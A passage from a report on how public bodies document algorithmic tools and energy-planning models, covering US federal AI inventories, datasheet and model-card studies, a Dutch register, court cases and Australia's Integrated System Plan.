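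Agencies also classified similar uses differently. PATTERN, a tool that scores the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, appeared twice in the 2025 inventory. The Office of Justice Programs classified it as high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not.

**Answers gained and lost.** Das and colleagues compared answers only for linked uses where the agency had to answer the question in both 2024 and 2025, to avoid mistaking a change in the rules for an agency's failure to answer. Across four such questions, the Department of Justice supplied 89% of the answers that were new in 2025, and the Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 84% of those that disappeared. The table gives the figures for three of the questions.

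| Question | Uses compared | Answers gained | Of these, Justice | Answers lost | Of these, Veterans Affairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What data does it use? | 548 | 140 | 105 | 46 | 34 |
| Does it use personal information? | 485 | 102 | 100 | 90 | 76 |
| Does it have security approval? | 548 | 110 | 105 | 89 | 84 |

Government-wide totals hide these changes. The number of answers about personal information rose by only 12 overall, even though one department had started answering and another had largely stopped. An auditor would learn more from each agency's completion rate.

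The lost answers included useful detail. In 2024, Veterans Affairs described the data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score, including patients' diagnoses, medications and social history. It also stated that the model used race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status. All of these answers were blank in 2025, though nothing in the inventory indicates that the tool had changed.

Sometimes an agency changed its answers from one year to the next. Hurricane Score is a Department of Homeland Security tool that can lead to stricter or more lenient requirements for a person. In 2024 the department named false positives and bias as sources of error, and reported an established process for people to contest an outcome. In 2025 it mentioned only false positives and reported that the law did not allow an appeal. It explained neither change, and someone who read only the 2025 entry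 would not know that the answers had changed.

Agencies reported established operator training for only 18.1% of high-impact uses in 2025. This figure may understate how many operators had training because it counts only what agencies reported. The Justice Department described training as in progress in every entry, and Veterans Affairs always left the question blank. Veterans Affairs had at least 94 of the roughly 227 high-impact uses in operation, so excluding it would raise the share to 30% or more, which would still be low for tools that can affect people's rights or safety.

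The 2024 form also included a question about whether documentation, such as performance measures and intended use, was available for review. Agencies reported complete documentation for 17.2% of entries, limited documentation for 31.9% and none for 16.3%. The White House dropped the question in 2025, along with one on whether the AI could act without direct human involvement. Readers therefore cannot tell from the 2025 inventory whether documentation has improved.

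Records can have fewer blanks without giving more information. Among entries required to answer a question about demographic variables, the share with no answer fell from 57.6% to 34.5%. But the number that named the variables also fell, from 65 to 36, even though the inventory had grown by more than two-thirds. Many of the others gave only a general assurance, such as that the system complied with the law.

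These figures describe what agencies wrote, which outside researchers can seldom verify. Das and colleagues cite a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The review found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 inventories it examined. Because that figure combines missing and wrong information, it does not show how often an agency's answer was false, but it is a good reason not to assume that a completed field is accurate.

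### Why the gaps persist

Das and colleagues cite earlier research that attributes reporting gaps to weak incentives, scarce resources, a lack of good faith and forms that fit badly into ordinary work. They did not test these explanations, but the one about incentives is plausible. Officials invite criticism by describing a tool's weaknesses in full, and they usually face no consequences for being vague.

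A register's purpose affects what agencies put in it. Peljto and colleagues argue that the German marketplace mainly helps public bodies find and reuse each other's systems. An agency has good reason to advertise a successful chatbot there, but little reason to publish a worrying impact assessment.

In Australia, neither the policy nor the standard sets a penalty for agencies that ignore it. Weatherall and colleagues add that the courts would probably give a citizen little help, because they have traditionally been reluctant to grant a remedy when an agency breaches a policy rather than a law.

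A penalty may not be enough to make records complete if agencies also classify their own tools. According to news reports cited by Das and colleagues, Veterans Affairs filled in its missing answers for most uses after the April 2026 deadline for safeguards and moved the rest to categories that did not require them. The threat of having to stop using the tools may well have prompted the answers, but the agency could also clear blanks by reclassifying uses. Someone outside the agency would need to check the reclassified uses.

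The lack of permanent identifiers makes such checks much harder. An auditor who wants to know which tools left the high-impact category must first repeat much of the matching that Das and colleagues did. Das and colleagues recommend that agencies give each use a permanent identifier and keep old answers visible. When a use changes category, they want the agency to report the old and new categories, the evidence and the office responsible. They also want public files to distinguish a required answer that is missing from one that is pending, withheld by law or no longer required.

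Canada could adopt these measures in its second federal AI register, which is due by the end of 2026 and will replace the 2025 version. Das and colleagues expect the same problems in the new register if entries have no permanent identifiers and the government keeps no record of changes to the form.

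## Whether documentation improves oversight of public bodies

Filling the gaps in public records takes officials time, so it is worth doing only if somebody can use the fuller records to correct a problem.

### What would count as better oversight

Documentation improves oversight if it makes at least one of these outcomes more likely:

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Somebody finds an error | An assurer sees that officials have read 2010 prices as cash amounts |
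| Officials change a decision | Councillors learn that a flood plan leaves no money for overruns, and choose another |
| A challenge succeeds | A farmer's neighbours persuade a court to overturn a permit |
| An organisation repairs or stops a harmful tool | A benefits agency withdraws software that rejects eligible people |

An improvement in oversight does not prove that documentation helped, because it might have happened anyway. Error counts are also ambiguous, since a rise may mean that reviewers are looking harder or that analysts are making more mistakes. Good records could also lower the count, because analysts may take more care when they know somebody will read their reasons.

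The clearest test would be a trial in which a government picked 50 of 100 agencies at random, required them to publish full records, and compared the two groups a few years later. Researchers have mostly tested much smaller steps. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviewed 37 proposed forms of documentation and 22 studies of documentation in practice. It found only limited evidence directly linking documentation to better governance. Most of the findings came from a single point in time, so they could not show whether an organisation's decisions improved after it began keeping records.

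Winecoff and Bogen may have missed some studies in their review, because they chose studies for their relevance and did not search by fixed rules. They also focused mainly on how organisations govern their own AI, and much less on how a court or a parliament holds an agency to account.

Liang and colleagues recorded a 29% rise in downloads for one batch of models, but easily measured results like this may have little to do with oversight.

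### Engineers with and without a datasheet

A record can only help if its readers notice what is wrong. *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020) tested this with 23 people who worked with machine learning or were studying it. Each received an invented request from a national jewellery chain for software to detect faces in its shops, and later to recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour.

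Participants also received 171 photographs for training the software. Boyd had deliberately made the set unbalanced, so that about 71% of the photographs showed men and 89% showed people who appeared to be white. Boyd gave a datasheet to 11 randomly chosen participants and none to the other 12. The datasheet disclosed that the photographs reflected the mostly white and male users of the website they came from, and that the people in them had not necessarily agreed to publication.

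Participants thought aloud for about 25 minutes while they planned what to do. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with general questions and ending with a direct one about ethical or legal issues. The table shows when each participant first mentioned an ethical problem.

| First mention | With a datasheet | Without a datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| While working, without a prompt | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
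| After the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The participant who never mentioned a problem had a datasheet but did not read it.

Random assignment makes this one of the few studies that could show cause and effect, but the groups were very small. If the datasheet had no effect and the same 11 people would have mentioned a problem anyway, chance alone would put seven or more of them in the datasheet group about 15% of the time. Of the seven people in that group who mentioned a problem, only four were looking at the datasheet when they first did so. The sessions also took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were on many people's minds.

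The participants' comments are at least as informative as the count. One engineer read the whole datasheet in order and at first joked about not caring about much of it. The engineer began to feel uncomfortable on reaching a question about whether anyone had analysed the effect on the people in the photographs, because the answer was "no". In this case, that entry was the most useful one on the form, though an agency might be tempted to delete a question it has to answer that way.

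Another engineer found the mere existence of the datasheet somewhat reassuring, and guessed that somebody had already raised the concerns about the data. This engineer still read it critically, but a busier reader might not have.

Noticing a problem did not give participants a good plan for solving it. Some wanted the photographs to match the shops' customers, some wanted them to match the US population, and others wanted equal numbers from each group. One planned to darken the skin of people in the existing photographs. Many worried about privacy or consent, but only two considered what to do about it.

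Winecoff and Bogen found that practitioners often have little influence over their organisation's goals and deadlines, so even an engineer with a sound plan may not be able to carry it out. An analyst in a public body who spots a problem in a datasheet therefore needs a way to report it to the person who can stop the project, such as the approver.

### Readers without technical training

Many people who oversee public bodies know less about machine learning than Boyd's engineers. *Interactive Model Cards* (Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 30 people as they explored different versions of a model card. Ten were experts in fields such as ethics and language processing. The rest were analysts who used models at work but had no formal training in building them.

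The experts doubted that ordinary model cards suited such analysts. One thought a card read like the summary of an academic paper. Another pointed out that people without training do not know what to ask about a model, and suggested adding prompts. In the researchers' interactive version, readers could type in their own sentences, see how the model classified them, and compare their data with the training data.

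The analysts' results support the experts' doubts. Winecoff and Bogen report that a significant proportion of the readers without technical training could not identify the model's basic purpose. One participant expected to lose patience after 30 to 40 seconds of searching for something. Because the study used interviews without a controlled comparison, it does not establish how much better people would do with a different card. The results still give agencies reason to doubt that posting a developer's model card on their websites will satisfy the public.

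Shorter documents are easier to use, but oversight requires more than that. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) compared a card on the risks and benefits of an AI system with a longer report, using 235 responses from 65 developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public. On a standard usability scale from 0 to 100, developers gave the card an average of 67 and the report 59. Readers liked being able to grasp the main points quickly, but some found the card too simple for complex decisions. Usability scores also don't measure whether oversight improved, because a councillor could find a card on the flood tool easy to read and still approve the wrong plan.

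### Effects on the people who write records

Writing a record might do more good than reading one, because people who have to justify a choice may think harder about it. Winecoff and Bogen collected mixed evidence on this. Writers who were short of time copied text from documents about other systems or left questions blank. Some misunderstood how bias could arise in their work and wrote that bias was not relevant. A reader would wrongly take such an entry as the result of a check.

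The review also describes a more encouraging study of Wikipedia communities. Participants used a documentation toolkit to discuss values and trade-offs in a model's design, and made better-informed decisions about how to design and use the model. This study comes closer than most of the research to showing that documentation can change a decision. But the benefit may have come as much from the discussion as from the document, and an official who fills in a form alone would not have that discussion.

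### Why public trust is a poor measure

Governments often hope that publishing records will increase trust, and experiments show that it sometimes can. In *Explaining why the computer says no* (2023), Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen asked people to judge two invented government decisions made with the help of an algorithm, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. He varied whether the algorithm was accessible and whether people received an explanation of the decision. Explanations raised trust more than access did, but the effects were not consistent across the two decisions.

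The experiments assigned the descriptions at random, so these findings are causal. They concern how trustworthy a decision seems to people who read about it, and none of the participants had to find an error or win an appeal.

The UK government has also chosen trust as a measure. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (Government Digital Service, 2025) set out plans to assess whether the published records were achieving their original aims. In March 2026 the Government Digital Service reported that it had analysed the records to assess how well they increased public understanding and trust. The announcement contains no figures and does not explain how officials measured trust. *Roadmap quarterly report* (UK government, 2026), which covers the same three months, does not mention the evaluation. Until the government publishes the method and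 results, the announcement is evidence only that an evaluation took place.

Documentation could raise public trust without improving oversight. Suppose one benefits tool wrongly rejects 1 in 100 eligible people and another rejects 1 in 5. If well-written records make the public trust both tools more, people will be more mistaken about the second. An accurate record of its error rate should reduce trust in it, and that drop would be a sign that the record was working. Researchers could test whether records help people tell good tools from bad ones by showing them records of both.

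An agency can also raise trust without disclosing anything useful to a critic. BritainThinks found that reassurance about how well an algorithm works would help improve trust. A department could easily write a reassuring sentence, but an outsider would need the error rate, the test data and the test date to check it.

Trust still matters, partly because people who wrongly distrust a sound benefits tool may not apply for money they are entitled to. But a government that wants both trust and scrutiny should measure them separately. The Dutch national algorithm register, for example, is meant to increase trust in government and make government easier to control. Those aims will conflict whenever an entry reveals a serious fault.

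### What a Dutch register showed to outsiders

Ombudsmen and campaign groups are more likely than most citizens to use a register, so their experience is a fairer test of whether it helps. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studied the register of an unnamed Dutch municipality, which listed 18 algorithmic systems in use and two retired ones.

The researchers chose an entry for Avola, a tool that caseworkers use when deciding whether somebody is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies written legal rules and does not learn from data. Eight people took part: four municipal staff, two from a municipal ombudsman's office and two from civil society organisations. Six of them joined three-hour workshops, where they received a large printed map of the system, based mainly on the register, and marked what was missing or unclear.

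| Subject | What the register disclosed | What it left unclear |
|---|---|---|
| How Avola works | The datasets it uses and the laws it applies | How developers had put those laws into practice in the software |
| Human oversight | Caseworkers make the final decision | Whether caseworkers have the time and freedom to disagree with the tool |
| Impact assessments | The municipality had carried out two, on data protection and fundamental rights | Who took part, when, which version they assessed and what they found |
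| Complaints | The municipal complaints procedure and the right to request information | How staff handle a complaint, and other routes such as the ombudsman or the courts |

The entry was better than many because it covered the legal basis and the complaints procedure, which de Troya and colleagues treat as useful context. But it raised more questions for participants than it answered. One member of the ombudsman's staff thought it gave "the illusion of explanatory power", and was more interested in how the tool affected people than in how it worked.

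In interviews, municipal staff added that a complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for the case. A citizen who suspects that the caseworker relied too heavily on Avola would therefore be complaining to that same caseworker.

With the municipality's help, the researchers then obtained the assessment of Avola's effects on fundamental rights. They found no evidence of rights violations. Whoever completed the assessment was asked how the municipality measured errors, and wrote that these were "so marginal that no number can be attached to" them. An ombudsman who obtained the assessment would therefore still not know how often Avola was wrong. The assessment also mentioned legal tests before the tool went into use, but did not describe them.

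De Troya and colleagues used the workshops to identify how harm could occur. For example, if a government database holds an old address or income, Avola might wrongly recommend a refusal, and a caseworker who believes that the software simply applies the law might accept it. If staff then treat each complaint as an isolated case, nobody may notice that the same fault is recurring. These scenarios are hypothetical, and the study did not find anyone whom the municipality had wrongly refused.

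This single case with eight participants shows in detail how far a well-equipped reader could get, but not how registers perform in general. The participants found good questions to ask, but the study reports no corrected error or changed decision. Publishing the two assessments with their dates, and a count of complaints with their outcomes, would have taken little effort and answered several of the questions.

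### What the Canadian visa documents left out

Das and colleagues' study of Canada's visa system examines the same problem from the applicants' side. It compares official documents with Reddit posts, but the researchers did not show the documents to any applicants. The study can therefore reveal what the documents lack, but not whether applicants would have understood or used better ones.

An officer makes every refusal, so anyone who wants to challenge one should ask for the officer's reasons and does not need to reverse-engineer the sorting system. Applicants could have worked this out from the impact assessment, but the assessment would not have helped with other questions they asked each other, such as whether to apply with their children.

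The documents also contain little about delay. The department rated the system as having little or no effect on people's rights and freedoms. One applicant wrote on Reddit that the official waiting time had grown from about 210 days to more than 390. Another wanted their parents to visit before a baby arrived in November and feared that a second refusal would harm later applications. Sorting speeds up routine cases, so people with complicated ones may gain little from it. An overseer who read only the impact assessment could overlook waiting as a possible harm.

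A regulator could learn more than an applicant from the same documents. The assessment mentions tests for gender bias but does not substantially address how nationality or wealth might affect decisions. Applicants often asked whether their passport would count against them. Although their suspicions do not prove discrimination, a regulator who compared them with the assessment would know to ask for approval rates and waiting times by nationality. The study does not report that anyone has done so.

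Das and colleagues suggest that guesswork could also cause problems for the government. Applicants who try to match the criteria they think the system uses may misrepresent their circumstances, which would give officers more to check. This is plausible, but the study did not measure it.

### Records in courts and audits

Courts and audit offices can demand records that a campaign group can only request. Two American lawsuits and a Dutch audit produced much firmer results than the Dutch and Canadian studies.

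Medicaid, the US public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes, pays for the care of many adults with developmental disabilities. Idaho used a formula to set each person's care budget. After many budgets fell, a group of recipients sued the state in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The state refused to disclose the formula, claiming it was a trade secret, but a federal court ordered the state to disclose it.

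The documents that mattered were the formula and the data behind it, which showed that the developers had discarded most of their original records because of errors and gaps. In 2016 the court ruled that the budget tool was so unreliable that it violated recipients' constitutional right to due process, which protects people from arbitrary treatment by the state. Answering a datasheet's questions on composition and processing would have disclosed the discarded records, but the recipients had to sue to learn about them.

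The Houston school district used scores from SAS, a software company, to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and relied on them when deciding whom to dismiss. The company kept its method secret. The teachers' union sued, and in 2017 a federal judge allowed its due process claim to go to trial because teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

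The Houston policy was defeated because teachers never received the documentation needed to reproduce their scores, and nobody outside SAS could reproduce them. The court did not find that the scores were wrong, and SAS kept its trade secrets. A public body that buys a tool on such terms may later be unable to defend its own decisions.

In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines the national government's spending and performance, reported on nine algorithms used by public bodies. Three met all of its basic requirements. The risks in the other six included bias, data leaks, unauthorised access and poor control over how the algorithms performed. The auditors relied on internal information about matters such as responsibilities, data and security, which the public bodies had not voluntarily published in a register. The Court has a legal right to the information it needs and did not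 have to sue for it. Nine algorithms are too few to give a failure rate for the whole Dutch government.

Each of these is a single case, and none had a comparison group. In Idaho, though, the link between the documents and the outcome is unusually clear, because the court relied on flaws that the recipients could not have demonstrated without the disclosed material. It is reasonable to conclude that the documents helped stop a harmful tool. How often this happens elsewhere is unknown, because cases that reach court are not typical. Idaho's recipients had lawyers and could see that their budgets had fallen, whereas a family whose street the flood tool leaves unprotected may never learn that a tool was involved.

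The cases also show why publication and record-keeping are separate questions. Idaho published too little, but enough of the data survived for the recipients to discover what the developers had thrown away. A court can order an agency to hand over a file only if the agency made one. The recipients would not have had to fight for access if Idaho had published in advance, as the AERIUS ruling requires in the Netherlands.

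### Box-ticking and false reassurance

Critics fear that officials will complete a form and change nothing else, and that the completed form will make the tool look safe. In the Dutch register, Avola's entry on impact assessments amounted to the word "yes" twice, and a reader might reasonably have assumed that the municipality had measured the tool's errors and found few. De Troya and colleagues warn that such declarations may give the public a false sense of security. Some developers in the studies that Winecoff and Bogen reviewed had a similar worry, and hesitated to write about ethical problems in case readers concluded that somebody had dealt with them.

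Box-ticking also takes time. In early case studies of one data documentation framework, practitioners needed two to three hours to complete a document, not counting the time to gather the information. At that rate, an organisation with 500 datasets would spend 1,000 to 1,500 hours. If it gave every dataset the same attention, it would have less time for the few that could do serious harm.

Filling in a register can make an organisation examine its own use of algorithms. De Troya and colleagues cite research by Esther Nieuwenhuizen, who called registers a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". To complete an entry, officials have to find out which algorithms they use, identify the risks and check that somebody is dealing with them. This benefit does not depend on the public reading the register, so a register may be worth keeping even where, as Rotterdam's Court of Auditors concluded in 2024,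 it is not clear whom it should inform.

A more basic reason for auditors to want records is that no test of the software will show how well an organisation governs it, as Winecoff and Bogen point out. Auditors can test a model by giving it new data, but running Avola repeatedly would not show who approved it, whether anyone followed up complaints, or which alternatives the municipality had rejected. Reconstructing this information later is slow and unreliable because people forget.

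This argument shows convincingly that some audits are impossible without records, but advocates of documentation sometimes claim more than it supports. Longer forms are not necessarily better, and an agency with a complete file is not necessarily well run. In the West Coast rail case, an internal paper included a warning about the size of the loans months before the competition collapsed, but this did not prevent the mistake.

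A practical test of a useful entry is whether an outsider could use it to prove the agency wrong. "Impact assessment: yes" is false only if no assessment took place. A more useful entry, invented here as an example, would be "In March, staff checked 400 of Avola's recommendations and found 12 errors." An ombudsman could ask to see the 400 cases, recheck a sample and compare the 3% error rate with citizens' complaints. Agencies have an obvious reason to prefer the vaguer wording, so the body that designs the form should ask for the number, the date and the version of the tool.

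## Documentation in energy and other infrastructure planning

Electricity planners use optimisation tools to decide which power stations and lines to build, and consumers spend decades paying for them. Outsiders need the model, its data and its assumptions to show that a plan is wrong. Researchers were asking energy planners for these long before governments began to publish AI registers. Australia requires a regulator to review whether the planner has explained its assumptions.

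### How a capacity-expansion model chooses what to build

A capacity-expansion model is an optimisation tool that looks for the cheapest set of power stations, storage and power lines to meet demand over several decades. It belongs to a wider family of energy models described by DeCarolis, Hunter and Sreepathi (2012), in *The Case for Repeatable Analysis with Energy Economy Optimization Models*. Many of these minimise the cost of a whole energy system, subject to constraints that represent physical limits and public policy. In simplified form:

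minimise the sum over all years t of (Iₜ + Oₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

Here Iₜ is the cost of building in year t, Oₜ is the cost of fuel, staff and maintenance in that year, and r is the discount rate. The decision variables are what to build, where and when, and how much to run each plant. Typical constraints are:

- Supply must meet demand in every period.
- No plant can produce more than its capacity, and wind and solar farms can produce only what the weather allows.
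- No line can carry more than its limit.
- Emissions must stay within any legal cap.

Suppose an island needs a new power supply for 20 years, and any one of three projects would meet all its demand. The table gives invented costs and the discounted total for each project at three discount rates. The island pays construction costs at the start and running costs at the end of each year.

| Project | Building | Running, per year | Total at 3% | Total at 5% | Total at 7% |
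|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas plant | $100m | $20m | $398m | $349m | $312m |
| Wind farm with batteries | $300m | $4m | $360m | $350m | $342m |
| Cable to the mainland | $200m | $12.5m | $386m | $356m | $332m |

The model selects the wind farm at a discount rate of 3% and the gas plant at 7%. The switching value, the rate at which the selection changes, is just under 5%. A higher discount rate gives future fuel bills less weight, which favours plants that are cheap to build and expensive to run.

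According to DeCarolis and colleagues, a discount rate can combine several judgements in one number, including how much future generations matter and how quickly technology will improve. Modellers may also give a new technology its own higher rate, called a hurdle rate, to represent people's reluctance to adopt it. Suppose the island spreads the cost of building over 20 equal yearly payments. At a rate of 3% for every project, the wind farm costs $24.2 million a year, including running costs, and is the cheapest option. If an analyst raises the rate to 7% for the wind farm alone, its yearly cost rises to $32.3 million and it becomes the most expensive. A reader who saw only the building and running costs could not work out why the ranking changed.

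Other assumptions can matter just as much. At 7%, a 10% rise in the gas plant's running cost would make the cable the cheapest project. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) varies several assumptions across the projections in its *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), including economic growth, oil and gas supply, the cost of low-carbon technology, demand from data centres, and government policy. Electric vehicles make up about 40% to 46% of light vehicles on the road in 2050 in the cases that keep the latest federal emissions standards for vehicles, compared with about 18% in the cases without them.

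Some influential assumptions concern how data is processed and never appear in a table of costs. A model may be too large to solve for every hour of 30 years, so analysts shorten the record of weather and demand, for example by using a few typical days. If those days leave out a windless week, the model will recommend too little storage. *Opening the black box of energy modelling* (Pfenninger, Hirth and colleagues, 2017) cites research in which the choice of shortening method was enough to change a study's conclusions. It adds that analysts often don't report the assumptions they make while processing data.

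Modellers also add constraints to stop implausible results. In a simple cost-minimising model, the cheapest technology can take the whole market even if its cost advantage is small. On the island, the gas plant would do so at 5%, although it is less than $1 million cheaper. To prevent this, some modellers limit how fast a technology can grow or how much of the market it can take. *A New Generation of Energy-Economy Modeling at the U.S. Energy Information Administration* (DeCarolis, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024) points out that these limits lack a strong empirical basis. Each one therefore needs its own entry in the record of constraints.

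### Why energy modellers want open code and data

Engineers can test a forecast of tomorrow's demand against what happens tomorrow, but planners would have to wait 30 years to test a 30-year projection from an energy model. By then, the economy would have changed in ways the model did not represent. In their 2012 paper, DeCarolis and colleagues applied four conditions that a model must meet before anyone can validate it against the real world. The situation being modeled must be observable and measurable, its structure must stay constant over time, it must not depend on conditions outside the model, and there must be enough data for tests. They concluded that energy models fail the first three.

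Outsiders can check the working of an open model even when nobody can check its answer. DeCarolis and colleagues list three problems that a closed model can hide: errors in the code or data, value judgements that determine the result, and parameters to which the result is highly sensitive. They reviewed 12 models and found that outsiders could not replicate the results of most of them. The review is old, and Pfenninger and colleagues counted several dozen open projects by 2017, but they also found that much energy modelling was still closed, even where it directly informed policy.

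*A collective blueprint, not a crystal ball* (Göke, Weibezahn and von Hirschhausen, 2021) recounts an early critique of global energy scenarios produced by IIASA, an international research institute in Austria. The critics, Keepin and Wynne, found the model behind the scenarios needlessly complex. Simple calculations from a few key assumptions largely reproduced its results, and the results did not hold up under small changes to those assumptions. According to Göke and colleagues, the critique was possible only because Keepin worked at the institute. An outsider might have taken the model's complexity as a sign of quality.

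Pfenninger and colleagues advise modellers to record where data came from, which units and conventions they used, and where the main uncertainties lie. A note on units might have prevented the confusion over 2010 prices in the West Coast rail model. Modellers should also attach a standard licence, because without one nobody else can legally use the code. Balmorel, an early open energy model, appeared in 2001 but had no licence until 2017.

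Some data must stay private because a company supplied them under a confidentiality agreement. Pfenninger and colleagues accept this and argue that publishing the rest is still worthwhile. For example, a planner could withhold one power station's fuel contract and publish the rest of the model, though an outsider could not then reproduce the result exactly.

Publishing code does not make a model understandable. When EIA released the code of its main model, the National Energy Modeling System (NEMS), the announcement, *EIA releases NEMS open source*, listed several difficulties. Dozens of developers had worked on the model over about 30 years, and much of the code was in Fortran, an old programming language. Users needed several commercial software packages, and data and code were mixed in the same files. Someone could download everything and still be unable to find out why, for example, the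 model projected less coal.

DeCarolis and colleagues acknowledged in 2012 that widespread testing of energy models by outsiders was unrealistic, and hoped instead for a small group of expert users. Such a group may be enough to catch errors, but everyone else then depends on those experts to explain what they find. A consumer group would get more help from a short account of the main assumptions and their switching values (the values at which the decision would change) than from the code.

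### The US plan for a more transparent model

Joseph DeCarolis later ran EIA and was the lead author of the 2024 staff paper on its next model, Project BlueSky. The paper defines transparency as making a model's documentation, code and data easy for "other modelers" to find and understand. This standard is demanding, but it leaves out the consumers and politicians who rely on the results.

DeCarolis and colleagues call open code "only a prerequisite to transparency". They planned to write the new model entirely in Python, with explanations inside the code. They would keep data separate from code, use software to document each step of data processing, and track every change to the code in public. EIA would release the model in stages, starting with a bare prototype, so that outsiders could comment before the design was fixed. The prototype's data were for testing only and did not describe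 any real country.

The new model was also meant to handle uncertainty better. With NEMS, analysts could explore uncertainty only by setting up and running separate scenarios, which was slow. The BlueSky prototype included methods for estimating, without rerunning the model, how much each input affects the result. These methods could help analysts fill in an assumptions log, where the effect of each assumption is often the hardest entry to complete.

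Progress since then has been mostly on the old model. EIA published an abridged 2025 outlook without its usual in-depth analysis (Latitude Media, 2025). By August of that year, the agency had lost more than 100 of its roughly 350 staff, according to Bloomberg Law's *Key US Energy Data Delayed or Suspended as DOGE Staff Cuts Bite* (2025). As of June 2026, nobody had added to the project's public code since 10 April 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' record of the code, *BlueSky*. Staff may have continued the work in private, but that would mean abandoning the plan to build the model in the open.

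EIA still used NEMS for its April 2026 outlook. It has rewritten in Python most of the code that connects the model's parts, removed many of the links to outside software, and expects to convert more of the model over the next year. *Download the National Energy Modeling System (NEMS)* (2026) states that the public can use the open code to replicate the 2026 results. A published rerun by an outside team would be the best test of that claim.

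Outsiders still cannot freely vary one important input to NEMS, economic growth. NEMS takes its economic projections from a model by S&P Global, a financial information company, and EIA says it can use only the three growth scenarios S&P supplies. These have growth of 1.2%, 1.7% and 2.2% a year to 2050, so a user cannot test 1.5% simply by changing the number.

EIA has also improved how it labels its results. It renamed its main projection from the "Reference case" to the "Counterfactual Baseline" and warns readers not to treat it as the most likely outcome. The old name made it easy to mistake the projection for a forecast.

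### Plans that cost almost the same

Even a fully open model can give a misleading impression if the planner publishes only its cheapest plan. Let C\* be the cost of that plan. Another plan is near-optimal if it satisfies every constraint and its cost is no more than:

(1 + ε) × C\*

The allowance, ε, is a small number such as 0.02, or 2%. On the island at a 5% discount rate, the gas plant costs $349.2 million, so a 2% allowance sets the limit at $356.2 million. The wind farm costs $349.8 million and the cable $355.8 million, so all three projects qualify.

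If the island's planners published only the cheapest plan, residents would hear that the model had recommended a gas plant, but not that a wind farm would cost less than $1 million more, or that the cable would cost less than $7 million more and avoid building turbines or a power station on the island. Estimates of building costs are rarely accurate to 2%, so the model gives almost no reason to prefer one project to another. The choice depends on issues like noise, pollution, jobs and reliance on the mainland, which residents are entitled to debate.

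Testing different discount rates would not draw attention to the cable, because with the costs in the table it is never the cheapest project. The wind farm is cheapest at low rates and the gas plant at high ones. But at 3%, 5% and 7% the cable is second or third by a modest margin, and it may be the best compromise if the islanders cannot agree on the rate.

Analysts can search for such plans with a method called modelling to generate alternatives:

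1. Find the cheapest plan and its cost.
2. Add a constraint that no plan may cost more than that amount plus the allowance.
3. Replace the objective. For example, look for the plan with the fewest new power lines, or the one that differs most from the plans already found.
4. Repeat with other objectives.

DeCarolis and colleagues list this method as one way to address structural uncertainty, which arises because a model's equations simplify the real world. If a model leaves out local opposition, for example, the best plan in practice may be the one it ranks fifth.

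The results can also show where planners have little choice. If every near-optimal plan includes a certain power line, the case for building it is stronger than if only the cheapest plan does. A useful record would therefore give the cheapest plan, a few very different alternatives, the extra cost allowed for them, and the features all the plans share. A water company comparing a reservoir, leak repairs and a pipeline could publish the same information. In Boston, by contrast, parents saw only the school timetable the district had chosen.

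Planners have good reason to settle on one plan eventually. Göke and colleagues point out that energy scenarios help governments and investors to coordinate, even when the scenarios prove inaccurate. A company will hesitate to build a wind farm if it does not know where the power line will go. Planners can publish the alternatives with the draft, then choose one in the final plan and give their reasons.

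### Australia's Integrated System Plan

Every two years, the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) publishes a plan for eastern Australia's power system. The plan guides private investors and triggers action on particular transmission lines. AEMO's *2026 Integrated System Plan* (2026) requires A$106 billion of investment by 2050 under one scenario, Step Change.

AEMO first uses a simpler model to identify possible networks, then a more detailed one to find the cheapest path in each of three scenarios. It compares a shortlist of paths with a future with no new transmission beyond the projects already under way or well advanced. A path's benefit is the cost it saves compared with that future, plus a value for lower emissions. AEMO puts the benefit of its chosen path at A$28 billion, a weighted average across the scenarios.

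The public can see an unusual amount of this work. AEMO's *Draft 2026 ISP consultation* (2025) links to workbooks of inputs and assumptions, an appendix on costs and benefits, and half-hourly demand data based on 23 past years. AEMO also publishes the responses it receives, and it considered 333 submissions over the two years of work.

Readers may not be able to follow published files, so the national electricity rules have the Australian Energy Regulator (AER) review AEMO's explanations twice, first in its report on inputs and assumptions and then in the draft plan. If the AER finds an explanation inadequate, AEMO must publish more material and consult on it.

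| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 July 2025 | AEMO publishes its inputs and assumptions |
| 28 August 2025 | The regulator asks for further explanation of some of them |
| 10 December 2025 | AEMO publishes the draft plan and the explanation |
| 7 January 2026 | The regulator identifies six more matters to explain |
| 13 February 2026 | Comments on the draft plan close |
| 25 March 2026 | AEMO publishes an addendum on the six matters |
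| 15 April 2026 | Comments on the addendum close |
| 25 June 2026 | AEMO publishes the final plan |

### What the regulator could not trace

In January the regulator concluded that AEMO had adequately explained most of its inputs and assumptions. AER's *Review report* (2026) then set out the exceptions:

| Subject | What was missing from the draft |
|---|---|
| Electricity output | Clear figures for how much electricity each technology would generate, as well as how much capacity it would have |
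| Changed inputs | An account of how changes since the 2024 plan had affected the results |
| Choice of paths | How AEMO had reduced about 2,000 possible paths to 23 candidates |
| Home and business batteries | Why the forecast for 2049–50 had fallen from 34 to 27 gigawatts |
| Slower construction | Why a test with limits on building and higher costs led to 7 gigawatts more wind power by 2034–35 |
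| Northern Transmission Project | The tests that AEMO had published for other projects, such as the effect of removing the project from the plan |

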